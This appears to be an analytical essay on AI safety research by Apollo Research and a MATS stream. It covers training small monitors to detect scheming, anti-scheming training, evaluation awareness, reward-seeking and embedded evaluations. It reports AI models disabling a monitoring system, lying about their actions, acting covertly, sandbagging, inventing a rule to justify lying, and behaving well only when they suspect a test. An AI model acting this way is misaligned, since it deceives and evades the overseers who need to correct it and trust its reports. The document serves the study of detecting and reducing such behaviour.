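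The method borrows from deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it acts. Here a monitor learns to reason about a written description of scheming before it judges:

1. A strong "teacher" model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the description and a trajectory, weighs an innocent explanation against a guilty one, and gives a score. If the score contradicts the known label, it tries again with guidance based on that label.
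2. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades these written judgements, and the scholars keep only the best one for each trajectory, provided that it is good enough.
3. A smaller model learns to produce the same judgements from the trajectory and a short prompt, without the long description.
4. In some versions, reinforcement learning follows. The small model writes its own judgements and receives a reward when its scores fit the labels.

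The training data came from five datasets, including STRIDE and Gloom, with up to about 8,700 trajectories in total. The scholars tested the monitors on six benchmarks that they hadn't used for training. Their main result concerns Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

| Compared with the trained Qwen3.5-27B | Detection | Cost per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | worse | higher |
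| Gemini 2.5 Pro | worse | higher |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | better | roughly 16 to 34 times as high |

The student was able to outperform its teacher because it learned from the teacher's judgements only after the scholars had checked them against the correct labels and filtered them for quality.

The cost gap includes only the price of reading one more trajectory, not the cost of training. It also depends on how much the models reason. One of the authors, who posts as aksh-n, explained that they had used "high" reasoning effort and that the cost of the commercial models includes their internal reasoning, which is especially long in Gemini models. With less reasoning, those models would be cheaper and perhaps less accurate.

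A company can use both. The interim report had already proposed having a cheap monitor read everything and pass suspicious cases to an expensive one. In the invented example above, the cheap monitor flags 5,075 of 100,000 trajectories. If a model that costs 34 times as much reread only those, the total cost would be about 2.7 times that of the cheap monitor alone, instead of 34 times. The expensive model could remove many false alarms, but it would never read the 20 scheming trajectories that the cheap one missed.

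Reinforcement learning added little once a model had learned from the teacher's judgements. Without that earlier step, aksh-n reported, reinforcement learning did improve the small model's ability to separate scheming from harmless cases, but the resulting monitors still detected less scheming than those that had learned from the teacher. Reinforcement learning may add little after training on the teacher's judgements because the written judgements already teach most of what the labels contain, which is only whether a case is scheming.

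Fine-tuning a model on thousands of solved cases ought to improve it, and a large gain may partly reflect a weak starting point. The paper's main chart leaves out the untrained models. According to aksh-n, most of them performed much worse and would have cluttered the chart, and some often failed to give their score in a readable format, which made a fair comparison difficult. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning the answer format.

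The objection is weaker against the comparison with the three cheap commercial models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since all four did worse than the trained Qwen on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. But those models relied on prompts. The harder comparison is with an untrained Qwen using the best of a dozen or so prompts, since on Kimi the best prompt matched fine-tuning.

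## What passed between the stream and Apollo's research

Hobbhahn runs both Apollo and the stream, so an idea can pass from one to the other without anyone writing it down. Papers, dates and MATS's pages document some of the links. Others are only plausible, because two groups with the same leader would probably work on similar problems anyway.

The influence is only plausible in the case of Apollo's December 2024 study. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, the study covered six models, several of which could scheme if the researchers pushed them hard towards a goal. Meinke's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* gives examples in which Claude 3 Opus disabled a monitoring system and OpenAI's o1 lied about its actions in over 85% of cases when the researchers questioned it afterwards. The stream's winter cohort started a month after the study came out, and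 the first project on Hobbhahn's list was to demonstrate scheming without any instruction to scheme, which the study had left open. But he had to write the list before the cohort arrived, so he was probably giving the scholars the next item on Apollo's agenda.

### Training models not to scheme

Apollo then worked with OpenAI on removing the behaviour. Their study, which came out in September 2025, used deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for teaching a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Hobbhahn explains the steps in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*:

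1. The researchers write the rules, in this case up to a page of principles against lying and covert action.
2. They give the model tasks with the rules in its prompt, and keep only the runs in which it behaves well and cites the rules in its reasoning.
3. They fine-tune the model on those runs without the rules in the prompt, so that it has to know them by heart.
4. They use reinforcement learning on similar tasks and reward only the model's actions. They ignore its reasoning here because a model that earns rewards for good reasoning may learn to write whatever pleases the grader.

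In the main training tasks, the model could finish the task only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and tell someone. A model could get full marks on these by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could finish honestly. They then tested the trained model in 26 other environments with a much wider range of misbehaviour, including sabotage and deliberate underperformance.

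Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers counted a case only if the model's reasoning showed that it meant to deceive, and six people spent several days reading to check this. Hobbhahn said that a looser count would roughly double all the figures. The strict count excludes accidents, but it would also miss a model that misbehaved without writing down why. Such misses are plausible because, as Hobbhahn acknowledges, the fine-tuning puts some pressure on the reasoning.

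The reasoning was also hard to read. Even before the training, o3 left out linking words and used words such as "overshadow" and "vantage" in ways the researchers couldn't fully explain. One transcript was about as long as *Macbeth*. In the few cases of deception that remained after training, the model sometimes ignored the rules, or cited them and lied anyway. Very occasionally, it invented a rule requiring it to lie.

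### Honesty or suspicion

The training could have taught the models not to deceive, or only to behave well when they suspect a deception test. Either would produce good test results. After the training, o3 and o4-mini voiced suspicion in about 5% of cases, roughly double the earlier rate for o3. o3's rise of two or three percentage points is too small to explain most of the improvement, because its covert actions fell by more than 12 points. But this argument fails if models often suspect a test without mentioning it.

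Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how the researchers checked whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. They deleted remarks about a possible test from the model's reasoning, and the rate of covert behaviour nearly doubled. The rate fell by about a quarter when they took reasoning without such remarks and added suspicious passages that the model had written in other runs.

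Suspicion therefore affects the model's behavior, but the model still acted covertly in many runs despite it. Hobbhahn suggests that models may weigh many considerations at once, or that deleting the visible remarks may leave the suspicion in place. Anthropic's researchers avoided that second problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing activity inside the model that they associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, although Hobbhahn thinks questions about cause and effect remain open.

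Ordinary training seems to produce much more suspicion than anti-scheming training does. In an OpenAI model without any safety training, stated suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6% over a long run of reinforcement learning. Apollo and OpenAI also tried removing every example that mentioned a test before fine-tuning their models, but suspicion still increased.

This has made tests slower to build, because Apollo now has to convince the model that the situation is real. One scenario for an o4-mini model involved its successor. The model wouldn't accept that a model called o4 or o5 could exist and thought the next one had to be GPT-5, so Apollo changed the whole setup.

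The scholars and Apollo were studying evaluation awareness at about the same time. Hobbhahn says in a talk that it became an issue for Apollo around the start of 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 1% or 2% of cases. The scholars published their interim post in February and their full paper in May. Their work may have helped Apollo, but Apollo had its own reasons to take up the subject, and Hobbhahn doesn't mention the scholars in the talk.

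### The same recipe in the monitors

The training of the scholars' later monitors follows deliberative alignment almost step for step.

| | Apollo and OpenAI's training | The scholars' monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | principles against lying and covert action | a description of scheming |
| Examples | runs with the principles in the prompt | a teacher model's judgements, written with the description in the prompt |
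| What the researchers keep | good behaviour, with reasoning that cites the principles | well-argued judgements with the right score |
| Fine-tuning | without the principles | without the long description |
| Reinforcement learning | rewards actions only | rewards scores that fit the labels, in some versions |

The borrowing is clear from the steps and from the word "deliberative" in the paper's title. The scholars probably learned the method through Apollo, because their mentor had just worked on a large study that used it, but the method is OpenAI's, so they could have learned it elsewhere. They posted their first monitors two months before that study was published, so the idea of building monitors didn't come from the published version.

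The recipe is easier to check in a monitor because researchers can compare the monitor's verdict with a known answer. When a model acts honestly, they can't tell from the action alone whether the model is honest or has noticed the test.

### What Apollo took from the stream

Monitoring has since become a large part of Apollo's work. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a new monitoring team split between research and product, which Hobbhahn leads, according to MATS. The team has published an agenda for improving monitors with more data and computing power. Its product, Watcher, blocks or flags harmful actions by coding agents. Apollo Research claims in *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (fragments of text) a month.

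The scholars' first monitors appeared almost a year before this update, so Apollo may have built on their work. But the update doesn't credit them, and a company that studies scheming agents could easily have decided to build monitors without them. Apollo's influence on the stream is better documented, because MATS now tells applicants that the stream will follow Apollo's agenda for the foreseeable future. Apollo is already training the monitor for the planned contest between a schemer and a monitor.

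Real deployments could also give the scholars more harmless trajectories. Their test set contained too few to measure very low false-positive rates, and a product in daily use produces many. This would help only if Apollo could share its customers' data, which those customers may not want.

Apollo has also hired former MATS scholars. According to MATS, they include Teun van der Weij and Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research. Meinke's mentor at MATS was Owain Evans, so his career is evidence that Apollo hires from MATS, but not that it hires from Hobbhahn's stream.

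### A company that sells monitoring

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving the non-profit that had hosted it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) said that it would be hard to meet the growing demand for its research and tests as a non-profit. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape that market. The investor 50Y led the first funding round, which pays for the product work. Donors still support some of the research and governance work.

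Apollo reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and can put its mission before other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds one. The other will exist only when the board grows from three seats to six.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which came out two months before the change, lists four rules:

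- Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it tests or expects to test.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of its evaluation.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules suit paid testing, but they don't clearly cover customers. A developer could buy Watcher while Apollo tests its models, which is realistic because Apollo is looking for customers among the leading developers and users of agents. Apollo also now earns money if companies believe their agents need monitoring, which is a reason to read its warnings carefully. Its test results don't look like a sales pitch, though. In July 2026, for instance, it found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

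### From testing models to a science of scheming

In May 2026 Apollo also made the "science of scheming" its first research priority. This work studies how training might produce a schemer and whether that becomes more likely as models improve. Tests of current models became the second priority, because they can't show what the next generation will do. Testing had also become harder. In February Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had ever observed.

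MATS's *Apollo Research Science of Scheming* gives the reasoning behind the new programme. Developers can reward only behaviour that looks good to them, which may not be good. If a model can guess what a training task is for, a task meant to reward honesty may instead reward working out what the grader wants. Apollo's July 2026 study found that reinforcement learning on production models increases reward-seeking, the habit of thinking about what will earn a reward and acting on it.

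Van der Weij and Meinke's MATS stream studies how models develop the habit of thinking about their reward. This habit is easy to confuse with simply earning high rewards, which a model can do without thinking about them. According to MATS, the two suspect that attempts in which the model thinks about the reward do slightly better on average, so training gradually makes such thinking more common.

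Even a small advantage could make a model think about the grader much more often. For example, a model might think about the grader in 1% of its attempts and succeed in 52% of those, compared with 50% of the others. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the odds that the model thinks about the grader grow by 4% a round. It would do so in about a third of its attempts after 100 rounds, and in 96% after 200. Real training is messier, so the scholars plan to build simple settings in which they can control how useful such thinking is.

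Another proposed project would measure how much nudging a model needs before it learns to fake good values during training. Earlier experiments produced this behavior only with strong nudging. If more capable models need less, the trend could help researchers predict when a model will need none.

This research tries to explain why models recognise tests. It could show developers which parts of training encourage this, but not whether a model they are about to release behaves well only in tests. Hobbhahn's scholars may have influenced the change of direction, since their 2025 paper had shown that models can often guess a test's purpose, but the argument for the programme relies mainly on Apollo's own studies.

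### Evaluators inside the companies

For models that already exist, Apollo wants to work inside the companies that develop them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing of a finished model shortly before its release comes too late, because the model can cause harm inside the company long before then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own monitors and procedures. The paper gives evaluation awareness as another reason to embed evaluators.

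In October 2026, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* narrowed the subject to whether models ever try to subvert the measures that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. It says a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence. These claims vary widely in how much they depend on a model not recognising a test.

| The developer's claim | How much recognising tests matters |
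|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Little, if evaluators can inspect the training tasks and rewards themselves |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | A great deal, since the model may behave well because it has noticed the test |
| The model never attempted subversion during use inside the company | Less, because the work is real, but someone has to notice any attempt |
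| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Somewhat, since evaluators may need staged cases to check this |

The claim about use inside the company in Apollo's proposal depends on monitors, which are also the stream's subject. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) breaks this claim into narrower ones that a developer should be able to make, including that its monitors cover all internal use, that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and that they are themselves trustworthy. The scholars had been working on detection since summer 2025, though on a much smaller scale.

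Apollo soon got a chance to try this. On 16 November, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI and examine all four areas. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three areas. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers how such limits affected its conclusions.

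Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, welcomed the pilot but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. By early December Apollo was complaining as well. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Meinke said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

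OpenAI's chief scientist praises Apollo's work on Apollo's home page, so Apollo isn't a detached observer of the company, but it criticised OpenAI publicly less than three weeks after announcing the pilot. If Meinke is right, the pilot can test at most part of the claim about training. It would leave out OpenAI's internal use of its models, where evaluators could study real work without having to convince a model that a test is real.
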